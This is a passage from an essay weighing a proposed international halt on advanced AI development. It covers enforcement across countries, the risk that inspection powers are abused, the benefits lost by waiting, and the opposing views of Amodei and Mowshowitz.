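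A state might also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only America and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. This approach is plausible for most countries, but much less so for a nuclear power that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

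Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither America nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence. Since then the two governments have moved to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Either government would need much more trust to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

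Others worry that a coalition of governments with the power to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers could use it against political opponents. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. They propose limiting the inspectors' authority, publishing more about the inspectors' work, and dividing control among several countries.

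Their answer is weaker than it looks because it depends on somebody building a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which they think nobody is on course to do. The new government powers, by contrast, would exist from the day the agreement took effect. Their stronger reply, given elsewhere, is that humanity could recover from an abusive inspectorate but not from extinction.

They concede that the halt would also sacrifice benefits. People could keep today's general models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but both would have to give up more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, so on his view the loss would be enormous.

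The earlier, generous estimate was that a year without AGI leads to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.8% chance of killing everybody. On that estimate, avoiding a 10% chance of extinction would justify waiting about twelve and a half years. Justifying several decades requires a higher risk, smaller benefits from AGI, or counting the future generations that extinction would prevent. MIRI thinks the risk is far higher than 10%, so on its view waiting is easily justified.

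Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, because Amodei's argument about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause.
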